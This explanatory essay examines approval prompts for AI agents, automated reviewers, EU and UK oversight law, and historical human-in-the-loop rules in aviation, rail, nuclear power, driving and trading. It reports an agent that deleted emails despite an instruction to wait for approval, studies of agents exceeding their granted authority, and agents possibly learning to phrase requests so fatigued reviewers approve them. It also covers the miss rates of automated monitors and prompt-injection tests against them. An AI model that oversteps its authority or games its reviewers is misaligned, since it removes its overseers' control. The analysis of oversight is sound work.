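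Insurers could favour either human or automated approval. In the running example, each action carries an expected loss of $5, so a company whose agents take 10,000 actions a year expects to lose $50,000 without any checks. At the catch rates in Anthropic's experiment, it would lose about $43,000 with human approval and $5,500 with automated approval. An insurer that used those rates would offer a lower premium to a company that replaced its human reviewers. But the rates come from a seller's own test, and past claims are a poor guide to rare, very large losses. A cautious insurer might require a person's approval.

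Administrators can keep approval prompts on even if their staff would rather turn them off. *Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a file that lets a company restrict which approval and sandbox settings its developers can choose. Claude Code's administrators can turn off automated approval for everyone. These controls give the decision to someone who worries about accidents and doesn't have to answer the prompts. Administrators can also use their control over settings to give agents more autonomy, as Garner Health did when it made automated approval the default for all 550 of its employees.

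Losses from agents' mistakes should make companies more careful, but what they should learn depends on how the accident happened. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for approval. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that the agent began deleting emails anyway, apparently because it had lost the instruction while condensing a large inbox. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. The approval rule was only a sentence in the agent's instructions, whereas an approval step enforced by software would have blocked the first deletion.

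Develeap describes a different accident, in which the approval prompt worked as designed but the developer approved a cleanup command that erased the whole home directory. A company might add prompts after the first accident, but an accident like this one might lead it to replace them with automated approval.

SmarterArticles also cites an October study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon in which agents exceeded the authority users had given them in 19.2 per cent of test runs. An agent can overstep without doing harm, but the result suggests that companies still need some kind of check.

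### Removing oversight or replacing it

Bypass mode removes the approval step, while automated approval lets an AI system give approval instead of a person. Even a strict-sounding approval rule may therefore not guarantee a human decision. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that Codex always requires approval for connected tools marked as destructive, but under automated review a second AI system can give that approval.

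Replacing the person with an automated reviewer probably improves safety if that person was as inattentive as the average tester in Anthropic's experiment, but the effect depends on how carefully they were reviewing. An earlier version of the automated reviewer missed 17 per cent of 52 overeager actions from real sessions, though with so few examples the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic called this a substantial improvement on bypass mode but "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully.

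Anthropic has since strengthened the reviewer in response to tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company that attacked it with synthetic examples. The miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. In another evaluation, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's models with automated approval. Only 0.09 per cent succeeded when the models ran in bypass mode, so most of that protection came from the models themselves. Against an OpenAI model with Codex's automated review, 5.83 per cent succeeded, though OpenAI updated that reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the result.

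Commercial pressure also affects how strict the automated reviewer is. Anthropic's March version had a fast first stage that, on its own, would have blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 per cent of overeager ones. A second stage rechecked everything the first had flagged, which reduced the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4 per cent but raised the share of overeager actions missed to 17 per cent.

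In the running example, the second stage's extra misses add 52 cents of expected loss per action. The stage is still worthwhile if a needless refusal costs more than about $6.40. A refusal that takes five minutes of a person's time costs $8.33, but one that the agent works around in a few seconds costs much less. The first stage alone refuses 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, so a session would reach the limit of 20 refusals after about 235 harmless actions, and people would start getting approval prompts again.

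Anthropic published these figures, but a seller could make its reviewer less strict without telling anyone. Customers would immediately notice fewer interruptions but might not discover the lower catch rate until after an accident.

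## Legal duties of human oversight: official cost estimates and the dispute over them

Employers and sellers can loosen approval settings unless a law stops them. In the EU, the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) come closest to doing so. Both require human involvement in some automated systems, but neither requires a person to approve every action an agent takes.

### What EU law requires

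Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. It normally doesn't cover coding agents. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are running. These people must be able to notice malfunctions, interpret the output, override or reverse it, stop the system safely, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces.

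Article 14 requires that a person be able to intervene, not that they decide on each action. The oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. An employer whose agent ranks applicants might comply by having a trained person monitor the results with access to a stop button. Regulators might instead expect that person to confirm each rejection. It will remain unclear which the law requires until regulators or the courts rule on such cases.

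The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. A recital to the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows one of them to be the person operating the system. If each person catches 60 per cent of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 84 per cent but take twice the review time. The gain is smaller if both make mistakes on the same photographs. Police and border agencies, the most obvious users of such systems, are exempt where the rule is disproportionate under EU or national law.

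Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way, such as the refusal of a loan. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

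An agent that deletes a company's database doesn't breach Article 22 unless the deletion amounts to such a decision about someone. An agent may take 40 actions before refusing a loan, but only the refusal counts as such a decision. Under the contract exception, staff have to review only the refusals that applicants challenge. Suppose an agent decides 10,000 applications and 2 per cent of applicants ask for a review that takes 30 minutes. Those reviews would take 100 hours, compared with 5,000 hours if staff reviewed every application.

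A company can also stay outside Article 22 by having an employee make the final decision. European data protection authorities say the employee must have the authority and competence to change the outcome, and must do more than a token check. Someone who approves 97 per cent of requests by reflex would probably not meet that standard.

### A price for each system

The official estimate of what human oversight costs dates from before the AI Act became law. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, put it at €7,764 per AI system. Their study for the European Commission built the figure from three parts:

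| Part | Cost |
|---|---|
| A tenth of an experienced data scientist's time for a year | €6,400 |
| 27 hours of staff time for hiring, software upgrades and training, at €32 an hour | €864 |
| Additional software | €500 |

This was the researchers' assumption about what a typical company would need, not a measurement of actual spending. They wrote that the requirement did not fit their standard method well, because they could not know what oversight regulators would consider meaningful, how many systems already had enough, or whether companies would have to redesign their products. The total adds a yearly salary to items that look like one-off purchases, so it describes the first year better than later ones.

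The hourly rate of €32 is probably too low. Most experts at a workshop held for the study said it did not reflect what AI specialists earn. Doubling the rate for all staff time would raise the total to about €15,000.

The study's staff estimate of €6,400 a year stays the same however many actions the system takes, which is a larger problem for pricing the approval of agents. At €32 an hour, it pays for 200 hours of oversight, enough for a reviewer who spends 15 seconds on each prompt to answer 48,000 prompts. An agent that takes one action a minute, day and night, takes about 526,000 actions a year. Approving all of them would take 2,190 hours and cost about €70,000, or eleven times what the study allows for staff. That total leaves out the cost of the agent's waiting time and of the work that people never delegate.

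Renda and colleagues estimated the cost of a much looser duty. They list four possible forms of oversight: a person validates each output before it takes effect, a person can review it afterwards, a person monitors the system and can stop it, or the designers limit in advance what the system may do. These correspond roughly to approval prompts, review of finished work, a stop button and narrow permissions. Their costs differ enormously, but the study gives a single estimate for all four.

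During the public consultation, some businesses raised costs that the study's estimate leaves out. They argued that human oversight is especially harmful where a system has to react very fast, as in high-frequency trading or avoiding a collision, and that people sometimes make accurate results worse. They also warned that the duty could delay fully automated products in Europe. The study reports these objections but does not estimate the costs involved.

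The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, used the study's numbers in a paper that led to headlines about a larger figure, a $36 billion cost to Europe's economy. CEPS, the research institute that led the study, published a response (CEPS, 2021). The $36 billion covered the whole proposed Act, so it is no better a guide to the cost of approval.

### What the delay saves

Article 14 was due to apply to high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing this in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU digital law. The AI part of the package took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

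CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* explains that the rules for systems in listed sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit, now apply from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery and lifts, apply from 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months. These delays weakened the oversight duty before it had bound any company.

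Cost was only part of the reason. The Commission's proposal, reproduced in Riigikantselei's *Euroopa Komisjoni digiõiguse lihtsustamise Omnibus pakett* (2025), an Estonian government file, says that technical standards were missing and that member states were late in naming the authorities that would enforce the rules. Companies would have had to comply without knowing exactly what the rules required.

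*Digital Omnibus on AI*, a European Parliament briefing by Niestadt (2026), reports that the Commission expects postponing the high-risk rules to save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. The whole AI package would save up to €429.5 million a year, more than half of it by relaxing a duty to train staff in AI. The proposal itself gives a range of €297.2 million to €433.2 million. Both ranges span €136 million, so nearly all the stated uncertainty seems to come from the high-risk rules.

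The delay postpones several duties, including human oversight, data quality checks and record-keeping. If oversight accounts for a quarter of the saving, its share is €17 million to €51 million. For comparison, a company with 1,000 programmers who each spend 25 minutes a day on approval prompts uses about €3.3 million of their time a year at the study's wage rate. Between 5 and 15 such companies would together spend as much on prompts as the whole EU is supposed to save by postponing the oversight duty. The AI Act never required those prompts, so its official savings are a poor guide to what a broad mandate would cost.

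The estimated savings also include only what businesses avoid spending. If a postponed check would have stopped a hiring system from wrongly rejecting thousands of applicants, the total leaves out their losses. The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment because it considered the changes technical. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* calls the savings calculation "overly simplistic" and one-sided, and argues that the amendments make substantive changes without a proper assessment of their effects.

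Critics who think the Act requires too much are also unhappy with the changes. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) describes them as more cosmetic than real because they mainly buy time. The industry association CCIA Europe had asked for the two fixed dates that became law, while telecommunications companies wanted the rules delayed until a year after the standards were ready. The consumer organisation BEUC objected to the delay. Companies that still lack standards as the new dates approach will have the same argument for another postponement.

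The other part of the package, which amends the GDPR, is not yet law. The Commission's draft would let a company rely on the contract exception in Article 22 even if a person could have made the same decision. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October, in *Digital rulebook* (2026), that member states had agreed their position on this part. It now goes to negotiations with the Parliament, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Duball's *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* (2026) reports that in late November the responsible commissioner, Michael McGrath, was still insisting that simplification did not mean deregulation.

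### Britain and California

Britain has already gone further. It kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, companies have generally been free to fully automate significant decisions if they inform the people affected, let them comment on and contest the result, and offer human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

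When ministers introduced the bill in October 2024, they said it would add £10 billion to the economy over ten years. That figure covers the whole bill, including digital identity checks and a map of underground pipes and cables, so it doesn't show what looser rules on automated decisions are worth. The gain from those rules may be modest for lenders, which could often use the contract exception before. It is probably larger for companies that had no exception and paid staff to confirm decisions.

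California nearly adopted a much more expensive kind of mandate. Its legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained person aboard driverless trucks weighing more than 10,000 pounds. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both, arguing in the first veto that state regulators already had the powers they needed.

Like rules on train crews, the truck bills would have required companies to pay for a person to be present, however few decisions that person had to make. A hypothetical operator who costs $35 an hour and rides 3,000 hours a year would add $105,000 to each truck's annual cost. The mandate could also limit the truck's hours. Federal rules allow truck drivers 11 hours at the wheel between rest periods. If the same limit applied to operators, a truck that could otherwise run 20 hours a day would lose 45 per cent of its driving time, unless a second operator took over.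 Neither the wage bill nor the lost driving time would fall as the software became safer.

An approval rule for agents can work the same way, for example if a company has to pay for a night shift to answer two prompts.

### The dispute over compulsory approval

Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, has argued both that people should stay in control of agents and that current ways of keeping them in control fail. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, a February 2025 paper, she and three co-authors argued that the more control people give an agent, the greater the risks to people. They concluded that nobody should build the most autonomous kind of agent on their scale, which writes and runs its own code without human constraints, and that less autonomous agents could provide many of the benefits.

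The later paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". It starts from the irony of automation, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less its operator practises the work and follows what is happening, so the operator is least prepared when something goes wrong. Someone supervising an agent has to track a long plan, judge each step as an expert and foresee its consequences, even though most of the time nothing needs correcting.

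Mitchell and colleagues add that the decline can reinforce itself. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, agents learn to write requests that way, even if no developer intends it. The catch rate would then fall because of changes in the requests as well as users' fatigue.

The evidence for short-term fatigue is stronger than the evidence for lasting loss of skill. Much of the evidence for skill loss comes from developers' accounts of their own experience and from research on other uses of AI and automation, including a study of brain activity in people writing essays. It makes a long-term decline among people who supervise agents plausible, but doesn't show how large it is. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents are changing faster than researchers can study their effects, in reply to the objection that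 people will adapt.

The paper proposes that companies keep human oversight but redesign it. Its suggestions include planting known errors to see whether reviewers notice, rotating staff, enforcing breaks, and having people regularly do the work without AI. It also suggests reserving approval for decisions that need human judgement and letting people review related actions together. Some of these measures raise the cost of each review. A reviewer who takes an hour of breaks in an eight-hour day can check 14 results at 30 minutes each instead of 16, and a second reviewer doubles the reviewing time per result. The paper acknowledges that closer monitoring of reviewers can turn into workplace surveillance.

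Anthropic opposes rules that require people to approve every action because such rules prescribe one form of involvement. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* describes the company's alternative, asking whether people are in a position to monitor an agent effectively and intervene. Requiring approval for every action would also make experienced users answer prompts again that many of them had switched off.

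In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak make a similar argument about Cursor, a code editor with AI agents, citing approval fatigue. Cursor's maker, like Anthropic, earns more when agents run without stopping.

Anthropic's alternative is harder to enforce than compulsory approval. An inspector can easily check whether software stopped for approval, but a company could describe almost any dashboard as "effective monitoring". Compulsory approval also guarantees a pause, which limits how much damage an agent can do before somebody has a chance to look. A regulator could get some of the benefits of both approaches by setting a minimum catch rate and testing it with planted commands. A company could then meet the standard with people, software or both, but an inattentive person clicking "Approve" would no longer count as oversight.

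Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, surveyed 41 policies that require or encourage human oversight and concluded in 2022 that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies call for. He also argued that the policies do harm by making faulty systems look acceptable. An agency can justify adopting an algorithm it should have rejected by pointing to the employee who supervises it, then blame that employee when the algorithm fails. Green proposed that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the planned oversight works, before they adopt it.

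Green and Anthropic both doubt that compulsory approval protects people, but they draw different conclusions. If tests show that reviewers catch 5 per cent of dangerous actions, Anthropic's argument supports automated approval and better monitoring. Under Green's, people would first have to decide whether anyone should use the agent for that work. The low catch rate therefore counts against approval prompts only if the agent is safe enough to use without them.

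Green's proposal could be expensive because a ban loses all the output an agent would have produced, not just the output lost while waiting for approval. It makes the most sense where mistakes harm people who had no choice about the agent's use, such as benefit claimants, and less sense where a programmer lets an agent edit a private project and bears most of the risk.

### Every action or only irreversible ones

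Mitchell and colleagues and Anthropic could probably both accept a narrower mandate that required approval only for irreversible actions. In its study of agents' autonomy, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its programming interface appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, or about 80 in every 10,000. As a rough comparison, 720 of 10,000 actions at OpenAI went beyond the sandbox.

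| Actions that need approval | Prompts per 10,000 actions | Review time at 15 seconds each | Agent waiting time at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 10,000 | 42 hours | 1,667 hours |
| Actions outside the sandbox | 720 | 3 hours | 120 hours |
| Irreversible actions | 80 | 20 minutes | 13 hours |

The samples come from different companies and different kinds of work, and an AI model judged which of the actions in Anthropic's sample were irreversible. But even if the true share of irreversible actions were five times as high, the narrow rule would create only 400 prompts. Reviewers could also be more careful, since spending five minutes on each of the 80 irreversible actions would take less than seven hours, about a sixth of the time needed to glance at all 10,000.

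The narrow rule could also prevent more harm than the broad one, depending on how much of the harm comes from irreversible actions. In the running example, 10,000 actions carry an expected loss of $50,000. Under the broad rule, reviewers soon see more than 50 prompts and then catch about 5 per cent of dangerous actions, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did. They prevent $2,500 of harm, and their review time costs about $4,200. Under the narrow rule, review time would cost $33, and prompts are rare enough that reviewers might keep the testers' early rate of 17 per cent. They would then prevent more harm than under the broad rule if irreversible actions account for at least 30 per cent of the expected loss.

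That condition seems likely to hold, because a mistake that someone can undo usually costs less. The catch rate is less certain. People who see few prompts may read them more carefully, but if Mitchell and colleagues are right, they may also lose track of what the agent is doing.

The narrow rule is harder to write because it is not always clear which actions are irreversible. A deleted file can be restored if there is a backup, and a bank can sometimes recall a payment. Reading a password changes nothing, but it may make a later theft possible. In the invoice experiment, only sending the file to the auditor was irreversible, and by then the request looked harmless. If software decides which actions count as irreversible and misses a fifth of the dangerous ones, the 30 per cent threshold rises to about 37 per cent.

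A law could list the kinds of action that need approval, such as deleting data without a backup, transferring money, publishing, or sending messages outside the organisation, rather than rely on the seller's judgement. The list would need regular revision as agents gain more tools that act on the world. Resilient Cyber cites a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute in which the share of such tools in agents' tool use rose from 27 to 65 per cent. If irreversible actions grew in proportion, the narrow rule would create 2.4 times as many approval prompts for the same number of actions. Companies would then have a reason to seek an exemption each time the government revised the list.

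## Rules requiring a human after accidents in other industries

After serious accidents, regulators in aviation, rail, nuclear power, road transport and finance have had to decide whether to require a person where a smaller crew or a machine could do the work. Their rules varied widely in how long they took to adopt and how long they lasted. One European rule lapsed after 16 months and came back almost ten years later, while an American one took nearly eleven years to adopt.

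### A second person in the cockpit

On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 waited until the captain had left for the toilet, locked the reinforced cockpit door and flew the aircraft into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Three days later the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit throughout the flight. In practice, a flight attendant would enter whenever a pilot left. The recommendation was not binding, and EASA's *Authorised persons in the flight crew compartment* (2015) called it temporary, but many European airlines adopted it within days.

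Requiring a flight attendant in the cockpit during a pilot's break cost very little, because the attendant was already on board. If each pilot takes one five-minute break and a flight attendant costs $40 an hour, the rule uses about $7 of labour per flight. The crews bore most of the burden, and the pilots objected. *Minimum Occupancy of the Flight Deck* (2016), a position paper from the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, criticised the measure because it had not come from a structured assessment of threats and risks.

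In early 2016 EASA asked the industry whether the measure worked. EASA's *Summary of survey results on "Assessment of effectiveness of 2-persons-in-the-cockpit recommendation"* (2016) reports 3,784 participants. Individual pilots gave 86 per cent of the answers, so the agency also analysed a smaller group of 268 in which airlines, authorities and unions counted for more. In that group, 165 did not find the measure effective and appropriate, 81 did, and 22 had no opinion. People who saw new risks in the measure most often cited harm to security. The most popular alternative was better medical and psychological screening of crews. The survey collected opinions, not accident data, and EASA warned that the answers might not represent the industry.

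EASA (2016) replaced the bulletin that July. Airlines now had to assess the risk themselves and decide whether to require a second person in the cockpit. RTÉ (2016), the Irish broadcaster, reported that the agency had softened its position after talks with industry representatives. Claros (2016) called the new guidance "kind of loose" in *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy*. German airlines, including Lufthansa, dropped the second person in 2017.

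In February 2024 a Lufthansa co-pilot lost consciousness while the captain was in the toilet. Nobody was in control of the aircraft, which had more than 200 people on board, for about ten minutes, though the autopilot kept it level until the captain got back in. On 18 May 2026 EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) reinstated the original recommendation, citing this incident and three earlier ones. It also rejected the survey's main objection, because experience in countries that require a second person, such as the United States, China and Japan, and at European airlines that had kept one voluntarily, indicated that any new risks did not outweigh the risk of a pilot being locked out of the cockpit.

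In 2015 the main worry was a pilot who wanted to crash, and it is doubtful whether a flight attendant could stop one. By 2026 it was mainly a pilot who falls ill, in which case a flight attendant only has to open the door and call for help. The measure is still voluntary in Europe, and national authorities may accept an alternative if the airline documents that it is equally safe. The United States already required a second person in the cockpit before the Germanwings crash, and its rule never lapsed. The rule cost about the same there, so it more likely lapsed in Europe because airlines were free to drop it than because of the cost.

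### Two people on a train

In July 2013 the only crew member of a train carrying crude oil parked it on a slope in Quebec and left for the night. The train rolled downhill and derailed in the town of Lac-Mégantic. The explosions and fires killed 47 people and forced 2,000 to evacuate, according to *Florida East Coast Railway LLC versus Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), a ruling by the Eleventh Circuit, a US appeals court. Canadian investigators found that the driver had set too few hand brakes, but they could not conclude that a second crew member would have prevented the disaster.

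Canada ordered two-person crews for trains with dangerous goods within weeks. The United States took much longer:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2013 | The Federal Railroad Administration asks an advisory committee to review crew sizes |
| April 2014 | The committee's working group misses its deadline without agreeing |
| March 2016 | The regulator proposes a two-person minimum |
| May 2019 | It withdraws the proposal and tries to override state laws on crew size |
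| 2021 | A federal appeals court cancels the withdrawal |
| July 2022 | The regulator proposes a new rule |
| June 2024 | The rule takes effect |
| August 2026 | The Eleventh Circuit upholds it by two votes to one |

The reversals followed changes of government more closely than changes in the evidence. When the regulator withdrew the proposal in 2019, it argued that its accident data did not show that one-person crews were less safe. In 2024 it still had no data showing this, and relied instead on research into what crews do, first-hand accounts of near misses, and trends such as longer trains and a 41 per cent rise in the rate of accidents caused by human factors between 2013 and 2022.

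The Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024) estimates that the rule will cost $6.6 million over ten years. It gives no figure for the benefits because the agency lacked the data. Two-thirds of the cost is for alerters, devices that stop a train when a lone driver stops responding. Most of the rest is for paperwork, such as risk assessments and annual reports. The total excludes the wages of second crew members whom railways might otherwise have cut.

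The railways told the court that those wages were the largest cost. The regulator's estimate works out at $0.94 million a year, enough to pay nine conductors if each hypothetically costs $100,000 a year. If the rule kept 1,000 such conductors on trains that could have run as safely without them, it would cost about $100 million a year, roughly a hundred times the regulator's estimate.

The court rejected the argument because the rule lets any freight railway use one-person crews if it can show that they are as safe as two-person crews. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the judges discounted the predicted labour costs partly because the regulator might grant such approvals. They also noted that the 2016 version, estimated to cost up to $27.7 million, had banned one-person crews outright for some hazardous cargo. The dissenting judge would have struck the rule down, partly because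 the regulator had not adequately considered its cost, according to FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA's two-person rail crew rule*. The rule's cost therefore depends on how readily the regulator approves exceptions, and the railways call the standard "virtually impossible to satisfy in practice".

For now the rule changes little on the main lines. Vantuono's *FRA Crew Size Rule* reports that no large American freight railway was running one-person trains in 2024, because labour agreements didn't allow it. The rule protects an existing job, so the people who hold that job have a strong reason to defend the rule. The regulator received about 13,500 written comments on the 2022 proposal. More than 98.5 per cent supported it, and over half of those from individuals used a form letter from a union or another organised group.

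The unions' support probably helped the rule survive a period of deregulation. In June 2025 the railway regulator had 57 deregulatory efforts under way and had to remove ten regulations for each new one, according to Progressive Railroading's *Deregulation, streamlining NEPA, grant reform among FRA's priorities, deputy administrator says* (2025). Yet the Trump administration defended the crew rule in court. After the ruling, BLET, a union of train drivers and other rail workers, thanked President Trump and said it would ask Congress to put a stronger version into law. The railways' associations said they were considering their options.

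The regulator weakened the rule before it took effect by dropping the ban on one-person crews for trains carrying hazardous cargo, the kind of train involved in the Lac-Mégantic disaster. Smaller railways that had used one-person crews for at least two years may continue to do so, even with such cargo, if they notify the regulator and adopt certain safety measures.

### An engineer on each reactor shift

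In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water through a stuck valve. The operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency water supply, and part of the core melted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded by requiring a shift technical advisor, a person with engineering training who could assess an accident while the operators dealt with the controls. This was one of a group of measures meant, according to the NRC's *Task I.A*, to ensure that each shift has enough qualified people.

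The power companies paid for the engineers and passed at least some of the cost on to their customers. Covering one engineer's post around the clock takes about six people, allowing for leave and training. If each person costs $200,000 a year, the post costs $1.2 million. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90 per cent of the time produces about 7.9 million megawatt-hours a year. The post therefore adds about 15 cents to the cost of each megawatt-hour, or about 0.4 per cent of a wholesale price of $40.

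The duty has lasted for more than 45 years, but it no longer requires a separate person. According to NRC's *Issue 134*, the regulator has since October 1985 let plants either keep a separate advisor or give the role to a senior operator who has a suitable degree or a professional engineer's licence. The second option saves a salary but reduces the advisor's independence, because the person who is supposed to stand back and question the crew's understanding of events is now part of the crew.

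Even a separate advisor may be too busy to advise. NRC's *Issue 175* records the concern that plants were giving advisors other duties during emergencies that could interfere with their main job. A company can also give the person who approves an agent's actions other duties, such as responsibility for the project's deadline. An inspector who checks only that the post is filled would not notice these added duties.

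The rules for new reactors are looser. The NRC finished Part 53, an alternative set of licensing rules, in March 2026, and the American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* lists flexibility in design and operation among its features. The version the NRC proposed in 2024 would have required engineering expertise to be available to the crew, but not the traditional advisor's post. A reactor that needs no quick human action in an accident has less need for an engineer in the control room, so this change may reflect lower risk more than fading memories of past accidents.

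### Safety drivers in self-driving cars

On 18 March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver was in the car to watch the road and brake if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the driver had been looking at a phone, and that Uber had not guarded against people's attention drifting when a machine usually works. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

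Uber was testing in Arizona partly because California had been stricter. In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars because the company had no testing permit. Within days Uber sent its cars to Arizona, whose governor welcomed them.

After Herzberg's death, Arizona suspended Uber's tests, and the company put two people in each car when it resumed testing in Pittsburgh. But the death did not lead to a general requirement for safety drivers. California had required them in test cars since 2014. Before the crash, it had approved new rules allowing companies with a special permit to test without them, and it let those rules take effect 15 days after the crash. In October 2020 Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix.

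In October 2023 a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, struck a woman in San Francisco whom another car had thrown into its path. The taxi then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it believed Cruise had withheld information about the dragging. Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide and put human drivers back in its test cars the following year. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024. Waymo kept its permits and expanded. By spring 2025 it was providing more than 250,000 paid driverless rides a week.

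Regulators punished the company but continued to allow driverless cars, probably in part because safety drivers are expensive. If a safety driver costs $30 an hour and a taxi completes two rides an hour, the driver adds $15 to the cost of each ride, which would remove most of the reason for building the car. It had also become doubtful that safety drivers prevented many crashes. In a study of 56.7 million driverless miles, Waymo's researchers found 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on comparable roads. Waymo has a commercial interest in that result, but Herzberg's death had already shown that a bored safety driver might do little to prevent a crash. Unions campaigned for compulsory human operators in heavy vehicles, but California's governor vetoed bills that would have required them in driverless trucks.

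Robotaxi services still use staff in remote centres to help stuck cars with slower decisions, while the cars make split-second decisions themselves. Cruise's chief executive said in 2023 that its cars were getting such help 2 to 4 per cent of the time. At 3 per cent, one person could in theory support about 33 cars.

### Automatic limits in stock trading

On 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, and shares in some large companies briefly traded for a penny. Trading programs were reacting to one another faster than anyone could follow. Requiring a person to approve each order would have prevented that, but would also have ended electronic trading as it then existed.

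The US Securities and Exchange Commission chose limits that software enforces. Its Market Access Rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange and to block any that exceed preset credit limits or look like mistakes. The broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls work. Exchanges also introduced price bands, which normally prevent the largest shares from trading more than 5 per cent above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at a limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes, which gives people time to work out what is happening.

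On 1 August 2012, with the Market Access Rule already in force, the broker Knight Capital installed new software on seven of its servers but not the eighth. Old code on the eighth server kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. In 45 minutes it sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 from customers, and Knight lost over $460 million. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that pointed to the fault, but nobody acted on them.

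A person taking 15 seconds per order would have needed almost 17,000 hours to approve the orders Knight's system sent in 45 minutes. A working limit on the firm's total exposure could have stopped the orders within moments. In 2013, the SEC fined Knight $12 million for lacking adequate controls, in the first case under its market access rule. It did not change the rule's basic approach.

A trading error at Citigroup allows a direct comparison of warnings and automatic blocks. In May 2022 a London trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion. The software generated 711 warnings, but the pop-up window showed only the first 18 lines, and the trader dismissed it without having to read the rest. Automatic blocks then stopped $255 billion of the order. The remainder went to a trading program, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled it. British regulators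 fined the bank £61.6 million and criticised it for lacking a hard block that would have rejected the whole order.

Automatic limits also sometimes halt trading when they shouldn't. On 24 August 2015, the price bands caused nearly 1,300 trading pauses, many in funds whose shares were quoted far below the value of their holdings. The pauses made those prices harder to correct. Regulators and exchanges adjusted the bands and made them permanent in 2019.

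### Two explanations of why rules fade

The economist Anthony Downs explained in a 1972 essay, *Up and Down with Ecology*, why public concern about a problem rarely lasts. In his issue-attention cycle, experts know about a problem before the public does. A dramatic event then causes alarm, along with confidence that the country can solve the problem quickly. People then realise what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Interest declines as some people get discouraged, others get bored, and a newer problem draws attention. After that, the issue gets little attention for a long time, with occasional revivals of interest.

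Downs thought this most likely when the problem hurts only a minority, results from arrangements that benefit many others, and isn't exciting enough to hold attention. Accidents with AI agents seem to meet all three conditions. But Downs added that agencies and programmes created at the height of concern usually outlive it and continue to have some effect.

In a 2012 article on American financial reform, the law professor John Coffee described a "regulatory sine curve", in which oversight tightens after a crash and loosens as normal times return. This happens because banks are better organised than investors. Investors are numerous and scattered, and each has little to gain from lobbying, so they have influence only while a crisis has their attention. Banks are few, have a lot at stake and lobby constantly. If they lose the vote in the legislature, they may still win back much of what they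 lost when regulators write the detailed rules.

The European cockpit rule follows the curve closely, including the upturn. But those who wanted it loosened were mostly pilots, who had no profit to protect and seriously doubted that it worked. The legal scholar Roberta Romano, whom Coffee was arguing against, holds that lawmakers in a crisis tend to adopt poor rules that deserve a later review. On that view, the 2016 relaxation was a correction that looks like a mistake only because of what happened later. Fading attention and a reasonable review can both lead to looser rules, and we can't determine from a timeline alone which one did.

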